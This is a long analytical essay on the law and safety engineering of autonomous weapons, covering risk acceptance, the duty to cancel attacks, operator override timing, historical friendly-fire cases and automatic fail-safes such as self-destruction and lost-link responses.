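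The probability is also hard to estimate. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, and therefore remote, testers would need about 3,000 representative flights without a single such attack. Each flight would destroy a munition, so they are unlikely to run that many. They can instead show the software thousands of cranes, which gives a good estimate of how often it makes the mistake. But the probability also depends on how often a munition will encounter a crane, and testers can't estimate that without knowing where the army will fight.

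The standard adds a separate scale for software, because engineers can seldom give a sound probability that a program will fail. Its five classes depend on how much the software controls and whether anything can intervene. Class 1 software controls dangerous hardware with no chance of a safe intervention. Class 2 software leaves time for an operator or an independent safety mechanism to step in. Class 3 software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with independent backups. Class 4 software only informs decisions, and class 5 software has no effect on safety. The standard labels class 1 "autonomous" and class 2 "semi-autonomous", but Directive 3000.09 defines those terms differently.

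While the data link works, the munition's software is in class 2 at best, and only if the operator can notice a bad dive and stop it in time. Once the link fails, it is in class 1. For a hazard that can kill, the standard requires developers in both cases to analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and to do in-depth safety testing. If they leave that work unfinished, the standard rates the software's contribution to the risk as high.

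Code analysis is less useful for image recognition than for the control software that the standard's drafters probably had in mind. A trained model identifies a radar vehicle mostly by using numerical weights learned from example images. An engineer who reads the code therefore learns little about how the model will classify a crane in fog, so tests have to provide that information.

The scale also depends on assumptions about people. A program that proposes targets would probably fall in class 3 or 4, and so need less rigorous work than the munition, because the scale assumes that a human decides. If the human approves nearly everything the program proposes, the program has more influence than its class suggests.

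### Why an accepted risk can still mean an unlawful attack

Suppose the commander's search box contains a large building site, and each munition will pass one crane. Each munition's chance of attacking a crane is then 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 2,000. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the 12 attacks a crane is about 46 per cent. The program executive officer's acceptance is still valid, because it rests on an average over all the missions the munitions might fly. But IHL applies to this particular attack, and the commander has good reason to expect that it will kill a civilian. She has to move the box, choose another time or use another weapon, or be able to show that the expected harm is not excessive and that no feasible precaution would reduce it.

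The two judgements also involve different factors. Proportionality depends partly on military advantage, which the risk matrix leaves out. The matrix classes one death, 50 deaths and the loss of a $10 million aircraft with nobody on board all as catastrophic. That is adequate for deciding which official should look at a problem, but it is little help in judging whether an attack would be excessive.

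An attack can likewise be lawful even if nobody has accepted a safety risk. If the munitions' batteries sometimes catch fire on the launcher and no official has signed to accept that risk, a commander who launches them anyway endangers her crew and breaks safety rules, but that does not make the attack on the radar unlawful.

A signed acceptance can serve as legal proof that the armed forces knew about the cranes. A commander who receives the warning from headquarters can plan around it and cannot later claim she didn't know. If headquarters does not pass the warning on, she may launch in good faith, and investigators should then ask why nobody told her.

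### When the signer does not bear the risk

The official who accepts the crane hazard works in an acquisition office, while the crane driver is in the search box, and friendly troops with their own radar may be there too. MIL-STD-882E partly addresses this problem by requiring a representative of the weapon's users, at a level equal to the accepting official, to formally concur before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. Medium risks don't need this concurrence, even though they can include a death if engineers judge it improbable enough.

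The users' representative speaks for soldiers in the decision to accept risk, but nobody there represents civilians such as the crane driver, who depend on the lawyers who review the weapon and on the commander's precautions. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement of the department's position that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the human operator and the chain of command. Acquisition officials are usually outside the operational chain of command, so an investigation that starts with the operator may leave out the people who decided that an error rate was acceptable.

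Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how an updated directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly-fire incidents. He also warned that an incident could lead to restrictions on American access, bases or overflight. Such restrictions would harm units that had nothing to do with the weapon, as well as an alliance whose members had not seen the risk assessment.

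The best argument for faster approval is that delay also puts people at risk. If an official spends six months considering a counter-drone weapon, soldiers at an undefended base are exposed in the meantime. Hegseth's September memorandum on these weapons addresses that risk. According to ExecutiveGov, anyone who rejects a request to use one must sign an explanation and send it to the joint task force, and if an official has not answered after 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which appears to be the department's own release published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, adds that the memorandum does not authorise compromises on the safety of the public or service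 members. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, so details may have changed.

Under these rules, refusing a weapon is still more trouble than approving it. An official who refuses has to explain the decision to a task force whose purpose is to field the weapons. Approval requires tests that point to low or manageable risk, but published accounts mention no matching signed explanation. Investigators will want that explanation if the weapon later hits a civilian helicopter. Requiring one for approvals as well as refusals would add little work.

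British forces put the decision closer to the activity. For many dangerous activities, such as military flying, a named "duty holder" in the chain of command is personally accountable for risk to life and must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The duty holder knows the people exposed and can stop the activity, but may know less than the acquisition office about why the software fails and may have more at stake in the mission's success than anyone else.

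Having the people at risk sign for the risk themselves would not solve the problem either. A 20-year-old operator cannot audit a target recogniser, and nobody can ask the crane driver for consent. A more practical step is for the official who accepts the risk to write down the assumptions behind that decision and send them to every commander who receives the weapon. If a commander knows that the figure of 1 in 2,000 assumes one munition in 100 will pass a crane, she can look at the building site on her map and see that the figure does not apply.

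## Who may override or cancel an attack under way

A commander can draw a search box for 12 loitering munitions around a building site on her map, but the map may be out of date by the time they arrive. If someone spots a crane driver or a column of refugees after launch, the law may require her side to call off the attack. Their ability to do so depends on who has the power to stop the munitions and how many seconds are left.

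### The duty to cancel or suspend

Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as medical units do), or that the expected civilian harm is excessive.

The provision does not specify whom it binds. The ICRC applies the rules on precautions to commanders and everyone else responsible for planning, deciding upon or executing attacks. That includes the munitions' operator, who may be the only person able to stop the attack. But a scout who sees the refugees may have no radio channel to her, so headquarters has to provide one if she is to carry out this duty.

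The duty can also arise when no civilian has moved. Suppose the munitions are seeking out radars to clear the way for an air raid. According to the ICRC, the commander may take that larger attack into account when weighing the military advantage of each strike. If headquarters calls off the raid in the 20th minute, destroying a radar brings much less advantage, and a strike beside an occupied farmhouse that was acceptable at launch may now be excessive. Because the link still works, the operator would then have to stop that strike, provided someone tells her the raid is off.

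In the ICRC's view, states outside the Protocol have the same duty, because its study of customary law lists the duty as Rule 19, and customary law does not depend on joining a treaty. The United States, which is outside the Protocol, follows its own law-of-war manual. According to the Department of Defense's announcement, the 2023 revision added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets and describes a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The 2015 edition had denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). These passages are about choosing targets, but they should also matter to an operator who starts to doubt a target during an attack.

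Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 does not require human judgement in targeting. He reads its rules as prescribing an analysis, which autonomous weapons may one day do as well as people or better. On that reading, a munition that detected a red cross on a roof and broke off its dive could satisfy the duty by itself. The people under the roof would be as safe as if a person had stopped the attack, and an army would have good reason to want such a munition. But it could respond only to things its designers had anticipated, and it could not detect that headquarters had cancelled the air raid.

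### When nobody is watching

If a munition's camera films refugees for a full minute but nobody sees the pictures, it is hard to say that anything has "become apparent". An army could exploit this by not looking, but the ICRC says attackers must do everything feasible to obtain information, and must keep collecting and analysing it up to the launch and, where they can, during the attack. Instructions issued beforehand are not enough on their own, because the duty to cancel continues after launch.

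"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. According to the ICRC, using an autonomous weapon cannot itself excuse a commander from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. Her choice of weapon therefore matters even if her link has failed and she can no longer do anything. If she had a piloted drone that could have done the job, the law may have required her to use it. If jamming would have cut every link and the radar was about to guide missiles onto her aircraft, she may have had no feasible alternative.

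This reading is demanding, but without it an attacker could reduce its legal duties by buying weapons that nobody can stop. The ICRC wants automatic fail-safes for times when no operator can act, but it does not accept that fitting one alone satisfies the duty to take precautions.

### Stopping, redirecting and forcing

An operator who stops an attack may lose a chance to destroy a real threat, but her decision does not itself direct force at anyone. She still has to think about where the weapon will go, because a munition that pulls out of its dive still carries a warhead and will eventually run out of power.

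Redirecting a weapon to a new target is much closer to ordering a new attack than to stopping one. If the operator steers a munition away from a school bus and towards a lorry two streets away, she has to verify the lorry as a target and consider who is near it. Steering the munition into an empty field that she checked before launch is more like stopping the attack.

Forcing an attack means making the weapon strike something its software has not selected or has rejected. The operator may be right to do so, for example if camouflage netting hides a radar vehicle from the software. But she loses whatever protection the software's refusal offered, and tests of the weapon's normal operation may not predict how it will behave. A control panel with a single "override" button for all these actions would give the same person the power both to stop an attack on a building and to force one.

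### Who should be able to stop an attack

There is a good case for letting any trained operator stop an attack, but letting only a commander, or someone she has authorised, release a weapon, send it to a new target or force an attack. The person who first sees a problem can then act at once, when asking permission may take longer than the munition's dive. The Pentagon's directive requires procedures for switching functions on and off, but these do not settle whether an operator may use the switch without permission.

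A mistaken stop is most harmful when a ship or base is under missile attack, because it can kill the people the weapon is defending. Suppose ten people on a warship can each stop its defences, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly stopping any engagement. If their mistakes are independent, together they will stop almost 10 per cent of correct engagements. Against ten incoming missiles, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is about 63 per cent. If only two people can stop the defences, the chance falls to about 18 per cent.

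A ship can also limit a stop to one engagement, so that a mistaken stop does not shut down the whole defence, and let the captain reverse the stop immediately. If the ship is beside a busy air route, the captain may accept more mistaken stops than in the open ocean.

### The time condition

A stop command is useful only if it arrives before impact. The operator must detect that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and get a command to the weapon, which gives a simple condition:

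detection + understanding + decision + transmission < time left before impact

Suppose each loitering munition starts its dive 1.5 kilometres from its target and flies at 50 metres a second, so that it hits after 30 seconds. An alarm brings the operator to the right video feed in 3 seconds. She needs 8 seconds to recognise a mobile crane and 4 to decide whether to cancel the attack, and the cancel command takes 2 seconds to reach the munition and take effect. The whole process takes 17 seconds, which leaves 13 seconds before impact.

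If two munitions start diving at the same moment, however, she can stop only one. She spends 15 seconds on each in turn, so her second command takes effect at 32 seconds, after the second munition has hit. Without the alarm, she may not stop even one. If she checks the 12 feeds in turn for 10 seconds each, she will see a dive in time to stop it only slightly more than one time in five.

The army could have each munition report its target and circle for 30 seconds before diving. The operator would then have time to check three simultaneous attacks, but the radar crew would also have longer to drive away or shoot the munition down. The delay doesn't help after the 25th minute, when the link fails and commands can no longer reach the munition.

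### Four engagements a minute

The arithmetic is worse in air defence, where attacks can keep coming. Suppose one operator faces four engagements a minute and needs 20 seconds to review each. She can review only three a minute, so the queue grows by one every minute for as long as the raid continues at this rate. After ten minutes, ten engagements are waiting, and the next to arrive will wait 200 seconds for review.

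Even a lighter load can be too much, because engagements do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and average 2.4 a minute, the operator is busy 80 per cent of the time, and standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 40 seconds before she starts a review. That is longer than the munition's whole dive. With two operators sharing four engagements a minute, the average wait falls to about 8 seconds.

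If every engagement needs the operator's consent, missiles will hit while she is still working through the queue. If the system fires unless she objects, at least a quarter of its engagements will go ahead without her review, even though she officially supervises them all. A sensible crew would sort the queue, spending little time on objects that are clearly missiles and more on anything that might be an aircraft, but that depends on the system's ability to tell them apart.

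### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The aircraft had just begun its descent, at a little under 18,000 feet, when the missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

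The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their system detected the Tornado but displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at them. The battery sent the aircraft a friend-or-foe query and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in what they believed was self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The software had classified the Tornado as a missile because its criteria were broad enough to cover the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Many coalition aircraft were flying, and even a rule that rarely misclassifies an aircraft as a missile can produce mostly false alarms when aircraft vastly outnumber missiles.

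The Tornado did not reply because its identification system had a fault, most likely a power failure, that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own. The battery's crew still decided to launch, so the weapon was not autonomous in the sense of choosing its target without a person.

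The board found that the American troops were fully trained, although The Register (2004) described them as inexperienced. Their training covered generic threats, with little attention to Iraqi threats or false alarms. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board concluded that if this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

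US Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause, and The Cove describes several failures that compounded one another. Another Patriot battery killed a US Navy pilot on 2 April.

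The crew had the authority not to fire and a minute to use it, far longer than the munitions' operator gets. But they had no sign that the aircraft was friendly. Waiting might have given them one, but it might also have got them killed if the missile had been real. With the missing codes or a proper link to headquarters, they could have discovered their mistake without taking that risk.

### The Vincennes, 3 July 1988

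On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, argues in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, that cognitive overload was to blame. The ship's commanders were dealing with threats from aircraft and gunboats close to a commercial air route. He suggests that software that did more to combine and process the data might have prevented the attack. That is plausible, although the crew already had a correct reading of the airliner's course and did not use it.

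An order to hold fire whenever the crew's assessment differs from the system's output might have saved the airliner, because the Vincennes crew did not believe their system's correct data. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew accepted their system's incorrect output and needed a reason to doubt it.

### How long the power to intervene must last

Eklund's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* compares what governments and other organisations had said by late 2019 about human intervention in an attack under way. The ICRC and the campaign groups Article 36 and Stop Killer Robots used relative terms, such as "timely" intervention or "sufficient time" to intervene. iPRAW, an expert panel funded by the German foreign ministry, wanted a person to be able to intervene "at any point in time". The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents a large part of the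 developing world, called for direct control and supervision "at all times". Even Russia listed the ability to intervene as an element of human control in 2019.

The 12 munitions could meet the "timely" standard for the first 25 minutes if the alarm works and the dives do not come too close together. They fail iPRAW's standard once the link drops. They arguably fail the Non-Aligned Movement's standard from the start, because one operator cannot directly supervise 12 munitions at once.

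Eklund records Sweden's objection that a requirement of control at all times would cover weapons that armies have used for years without controversy. One example is an artillery shell that releases two submunitions over an area the gunners have chosen. Each submunition attacks a vehicle that matches its target profile or destroys itself, and nobody can call it back. CNAS makes a similar argument about an American bomb that releases 40 small warheads over a group of armoured vehicles. The warheads strike within seconds, so supervising each one would take 40 operators. Work warns that a blanket requirement could lead commanders to use unguided weapons, which might do more harm to civilians.

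This argument is convincing against requiring control at all times, but weaker against requiring timely intervention for weapons that search for longer. CNAS itself describes one such weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, an American loitering weapon that could search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas and longer searches. According to Work, a data link could have solved the problem but would have added costs and new vulnerabilities.

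In the JURIST commentary *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, the law lecturer Elliot Winter prefers the strictest option, which is supervision and the ability to intervene throughout a weapon's operation, partly because AI may carry racial and gender biases into target selection. He ranks the options on Eklund's list on a single scale, treating the power to cancel or modify an attack as weaker than control at all times. But what an operator can do is separate from when she can do it. An operator who can only cancel an attack, but can do so until the last second, may prevent more harm than one who can steer the weapon but loses the link halfway through.

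"Timely" is the most workable of these standards, provided armies must show through tests that their operators can act in time. In the April 2026 text quoted by JURIST, the expert group's chair asks states to ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner" but includes no such test. The requirement would change little for many existing weapons, because operators already supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, according to the ICRC. The drone at Zaporizhzhia would not meet the requirement because it had no antenna for communicating with an operator.

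### Who answers for a mistaken override

Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, addresses the possibility that an operator will stop an attack that should have gone ahead. Jensen does not think the law requires human judgement in targeting, but he and Sharp want commanders to be able to retake control of an autonomous weapon. They expect people to hesitate to do so, because the better a system performs, the more its operators will doubt themselves when they disagree with it.

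Under their rule, someone who intervenes should bear responsibility if the intervention was unjustified and made things worse, but not if it was justifiable in the circumstances, however badly it turned out. They give the example of a Soviet officer who declined to report an apparent nuclear missile attack, although his computers rated the data as highly reliable. The alarm was false. If it had been real, he would have withheld a true warning, but whether it was fair to blame him would still have depended on what he knew at the time.

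The rule is sound, but Jensen and Sharp apply it equally to a person who stops a weapon and a person who makes it act unlawfully. These cases should be treated differently. An operator who wrongly stops an attack may let through a missile that kills her shipmates. She may face military discipline if she was careless, but she has not attacked a civilian. If she forces an attack that the software had rejected, and the target turns out to be an ambulance, she may have committed a crime, depending on what she knew. The software's rejection would then be evidence that she had been warned.

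An operator can also be at fault for failing to stop an attack. If she sees a red cross on the roof, has time to stop the munition and lets it hit, she may have broken the duty in Article 57(2)(b). An army that punishes mistaken stops but never examines failures to stop will teach its operators not to intervene. The Patriot crew followed their training and rules, which was a good reason not to discipline them. A crew member who refused to fire and turned out to be wrong would have needed the same protection from discipline.

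Jensen and Sharp also argue that commanders cannot be responsible for an errant system they have no way to turn off. This holds if the off switch fails through a fault the commander could not have known about, but it is much less persuasive if she knew before launch that the link would probably fail, because she chose to send a weapon she would be unable to stop.

To judge any of these people fairly, investigators need to know what was on the operator's screen, when it appeared and how long a command would have taken to arrive. A recording of only the final order would not show whether the operator had 20 seconds to act or two.

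## Automatic fail-safes authorised in advance

When the link to the 12 loitering munitions fails in the 25th minute, the operator can no longer stop them, but they may still stop by themselves. Before launch, the commander may have set them to hold fire without a link, fly home, or destroy themselves after 40 minutes. Armies depend on these fail-safes most when nobody can reach the weapon, so it matters whether a decision made an hour or a year earlier can take the place of an operator.

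### Six kinds of fail-safe

Armies can combine the mechanisms below, and the last column gives typical arrangements, since no general rule assigns these settings to anyone.

| Fail-safe | Trigger | Safe state | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | A clock on board reaches a set time | The weapon stops looking for targets | The commander, within the limits of the battery or fuel |
| Area limit | The weapon reaches a boundary | It turns back or stops attacking | The commander or a mission planner |
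| Lost-link response | No valid signal arrives for a set period | It holds fire and circles, or returns | The designer provides the options and the commander picks one |
| Disarming | The mission ends, or a sensor detects a fault | The fuze can no longer set off the warhead | Usually the designer |
| Self-destruction | A timer runs out, the battery runs low or the weapon misses | The weapon blows itself up | The designer, or the commander if the timer is adjustable |
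| Flight termination | The weapon leaves its planned path or goes out of control | The engine stops or the airframe breaks up, and the weapon falls | Safety engineers |

A time limit is the hardest of these for an enemy to defeat, because it needs only a clock. An area limit works only if the weapon can determine its position, and an enemy who jams the data link may also jam satellite navigation. If a munition's estimate of its position could be wrong by 500 metres, a boundary 300 metres from a village does not protect the village. The designer needs a second rule, such as holding fire whenever the position becomes too uncertain.

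Flight termination is a fail-safe only when it is automatic. On a missile test range, a safety officer may instead watch the flight and send the destroy command, in which case the termination is an override.

It makes sense for a fail-safe to start with the safe state that is easiest to reverse. A munition that holds fire can resume searching if the link returns and someone with authority allows it, whereas self-destruction is final. The commander could have the 12 munitions hold fire after five seconds without a signal, leave for an empty field after two minutes and destroy themselves there. If a hill blocked the signal for ten seconds, she would lose a few seconds of searching but no munitions.

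### What the American rules require

The Department of Defense directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits to end the engagement or get more input from the operator. This requirement applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from senior review. For weapons that need senior review, three officials must check that the design meets the requirement before formal development starts.

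Seeking human input suits slow systems best. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that crosses the ocean autonomously but switches to remote operation when it needs human oversight, for example to avoid a collision. A munition 30 seconds from impact leaves much less time for human input, and a failed link rules it out. If the munition then can't stay within its limits, it has to end the engagement.

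However, losing the link does not by itself trigger the American requirement, so the 12 munitions can go on attacking in the 26th minute. If the commander wants them to stop when the link is lost, she has to make a working link one of the limits on the mission. The requirement also applies only to the engagement, so a munition could break off its dive because a vehicle had driven out of the box, then climb and look for another vehicle.

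The directive's 2012 edition barred semi-autonomous weapons aboard unmanned platforms from selecting and attacking targets that an authorised operator had not already selected if communications failed or degraded. The 2023 edition has no such clause, but it reaches much the same result through its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. A drone built to choose new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior approval unless another exemption applies. A missile may still finish an attack on a target that the operator chose before losing contact.

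But the old clause was clearer, because it governed what the design had to prevent. The definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do, so a drone that started attacking new targets because of a software fault would still count as semi-autonomous. The 2023 directive partly makes up for this by listing degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure that designers must plan for.

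According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair of the experts' meeting in Geneva recorded that their working description of an autonomous weapon depends on a system's capabilities, not the purpose it was designed for. On that reading, a drone that can choose its own targets when jammed is an autonomous weapon from launch, even if the enemy never jams it.

These lost-link rules would have done little about the Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia, because it had no antenna for communicating with an operator. A weapon like that is out of contact from the start of its mission, as the 12 munitions are after losing their link in the 25th minute. The weapon's users can still limit where and how long it operates.

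### Mines and torpedoes

States have required automatic limits on unattended weapons for more than a century. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, sea mines broke loose and drifted into shipping lanes, where they kept killing people after the fighting had ended. In response, Hague Convention VIII of 1907 required unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them, anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break free from their moorings, and torpedoes to become harmless if they miss.

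The rule for unanchored mines resembles a lost-link response because the end of human control triggers it. It does not require anyone to be able to recall the mine, and it allows some danger before the mine becomes harmless. In a current of one metre a second, a mine can drift 3.6 kilometres in the hour allowed. The convention also requires more than these mechanisms. Armed forces that use anchored mines must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping, and after the war each side must do its utmost to remove the mines it laid.

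The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the CCW sets reliability figures for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that makes it inoperable when an essential part, such as the battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

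If an army scatters 10,000 mines that just meet these figures, about 1,000 will fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Some of those could remain dangerous for months, but by day 120 only about ten will still work. The backup therefore has to disable 99 of every 100 mines that the first mechanism fails to destroy. The other 990 or so no longer work, but they still contain explosive, and a farmer cannot tell them from the ten that do. A clearance team has to treat all 1,000 as live, so the protocol keeps the side that laid the mines responsible for clearing them.

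The same figures would be poor for the 12 munitions. If each had a 10 per cent chance of failing to destroy itself, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 72 per cent. A backup that cut the risk for each munition to one in 1,000 would reduce that chance to about 1.2 per cent.

The protocol also contains an early version of the choice between human supervision and an automatic mechanism. Troops who lay anti-personnel mines by hand may use types that do not meet the self-destruction figures, but only inside a marked area that soldiers monitor and that has a fence or other barrier to keep civilians out. They normally have to clear the mines before they leave. Mines that meet the figures can lie outside such an area without monitoring.

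Later treaties relied less on self-destruction. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines makes no exception for mines that destroy themselves, since a mine set to become harmless after 30 days can still maim a child before then. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons containing fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. A weapon with these fail-safes must still meet the limits on number, weight and targeting to qualify.

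### Whether a fail-safe counts as human control

The argument for counting it is that a person decided both the condition and the response. That person may have had days to decide, with lawyers, engineers and test results available, whereas the operator in the earlier example has a few seconds to recognise a crane. A timer also avoids the mistakes an operator can make when tired or looking at the wrong screen.

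Devitt develops this idea into an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient records which treatments she would want if she became unable to decide. People with authority would work out beforehand, with experts, what an autonomous system may do in future situations. Devitt proposes this for swarms too large to follow, weapons that act too fast for people, and systems so slow that people stop paying attention. Planners would slow down a simulation of a fast weapon until they could examine each decision, and speed up a simulation of a slow underwater vehicle.

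Under her proposal, commanders would have to prepare by working with the system in training, exercises and trials until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets. She also treats control as a matter of command, since a commander can be responsible for how forces use a weapon without constantly steering it. Armies already work this way when a unit follows orders its commander gave the day before.

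The directive Devitt describes could authorise attacks as well as stops, so it covers more than fail-safes. Advance authorisation is usually easier to justify for a stop than for an attack, because a munition that wrongly attacks may kill someone, whereas if it wrongly holds fire, the commander may lose a radar vehicle.

The main argument against counting a fail-safe as control is that a fail-safe responds only to the condition someone wrote down. No sensor measures whether the expected harm to newly arrived refugees would be excessive. Devitt's own account of moral responsibility makes this argument harder to answer, because it holds that people are not responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen. If nobody could have foreseen the refugees, then neither the commander who issued the directive nor anyone else has made a decision about them.

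The medical comparison is also weakest here. Doctors and relatives reading a care directive at the bedside may see that the patient never imagined her situation, but nobody is beside a munition to interpret its instructions. The patient also accepts risks to her own body, whereas the commander's directive puts other people at risk.

These objections are sound, but they apply less to a fail-safe with a broad trigger. If the munitions hold fire as soon as the link fails, the refugees who arrive in the 30th minute are safe, although neither the commander nor the software foresaw them. The fail-safe acts because no one can judge the situation any longer, whatever has changed on the ground. A timer that ends the search in the 40th minute would leave the refugees in danger for ten minutes. Holding fire gives up 15 of the 40 minutes of search time, even on days when no refugees come.

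A fail-safe is therefore best seen as a way for people to control particular risks. The timer limits how long the danger lasts, the boundary limits where it occurs, and the lost-link response determines what happens without supervision. Whoever sets any of them has to understand what triggers it, how the weapon will respond, and what is likely to be around the weapon at the time. If the manufacturer chose the default lost-link response and the commander never learned what it was, she did not decide how the munition would behave after losing contact.

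### The "and/or" in the Geneva text

In one measure of its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS asked states to ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. The last three terms come from the law on mines. Under Amended Protocol II, self-neutralisation means that a built-in mechanism makes the mine inoperable, and self-deactivation means that the mine stops working because an essential component runs out.

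Read literally, "and/or" allows a state to use either safeguard without the other. A state could field a munition that destroys itself at the end but that nobody can stop, or one that an operator can stop but that has no automatic mechanism. If the link to the second munition failed, the operator could no longer stop it, and it would have no other safeguard under this measure.

The case for the flexibility is reasonable. Like the artillery shell in Sweden's objection, a torpedo without a guidance wire may act too quickly for anyone to recall it. Adding a link could also make some weapons easier to jam or find.

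But timely deactivation and self-destruction address different dangers. Deactivation lets someone respond to new information during the mission, while self-destruction limits how long a forgotten or unreachable weapon stays dangerous. If one of the 12 munitions dives in the 20th minute, self-destruction in the 40th can't protect the person beneath it. A working stop command could save that person, but it would have no effect after the 25th minute.

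The "or" also would not change a state's other duties, including the duty to cancel an attack where feasible. So a self-destruct mechanism can reasonably replace a stop command when the weapon acts within seconds or searches where nobody expects civilians, but it should not when the weapon spends most of an hour over inhabited land and the army could have fitted a link. A clearer clause would require an automatic mechanism on every such weapon and timely deactivation by a person wherever feasible.

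The words "by a person" would matter because the December clause does not identify who or what does the deactivating. A munition that switches itself off after 40 minutes could arguably satisfy both halves of the sentence even if no human could intervene.

Public accounts of the September session do not make clear whether the final report keeps the "and/or". In August the ICRC urged states to retain the July draft's detailed measures on human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, lists among them the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon. The chair did not mention deactivation when he explained his revisions on 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, or when he presented the adopted report the following week. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous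 weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public the day after the talks ended, but UNODA has since listed it among the session's documents. The December wording was provisional, so a state cannot cite it as the agreed rule.

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy has a broader clause. The United States launched this non-binding text, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They undertake to safeguard against failures, for example by being able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The wording closely follows the American principle that AI should be "governable", which the Department of Defense adopted in 2020 and repeats in its directive. An advisory board's 2019 proposal for that principle referred to "human or automated" disengagement. The department left those words out, but neither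 the principle nor the declaration requires a person to give the command.

The declaration's example also covers only unintended behaviour. If a munition dives at a real radar vehicle while refugees walk past it, the software is doing what its designers intended. The mistake is in the commander's information about the area, which is out of date. A safeguard that detects only malfunctions would let the attack continue.

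### When the safe state is dangerous

Suppose a ship's automatic gun holds fire whenever it loses the feed that shows friendly aircraft. This is sensible in peacetime, but during a missile attack the crew may die if the gun holds fire. Assume that the gun never misses and that an approaching object is either a missile that would kill 20 sailors or a friendly aircraft carrying two people. Firing then results in fewer expected deaths if the chance that the object is a missile exceeds about 9 per cent. If the aircraft might instead be an airliner carrying 290 people, that threshold rises to about 94 per cent.

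No single setting suits both situations, so the captain needs to choose one for the waters she is in and change it when the threat changes. The calculation also omits her legal duty to do what is feasible to verify a target, even when the odds favour firing. A better safe state for this gun might be to stop selecting targets by itself and let the crew approve each shot. With only seconds left, the crew may not be able to respond to every missile, but they would have an option between a gun that shoots at everything and one that has switched itself off.

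A munition's safe state can endanger people on the ground. Suppose the 12 munitions destroy themselves in the 40th minute wherever they are, and settlements cover 4 per cent of the search box. If none has found a target and each is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, the chance that at least one explodes over a settlement is about 39 per cent. Disarming them first would prevent the explosion, but they could still fall on homes, with warheads that a child might find.

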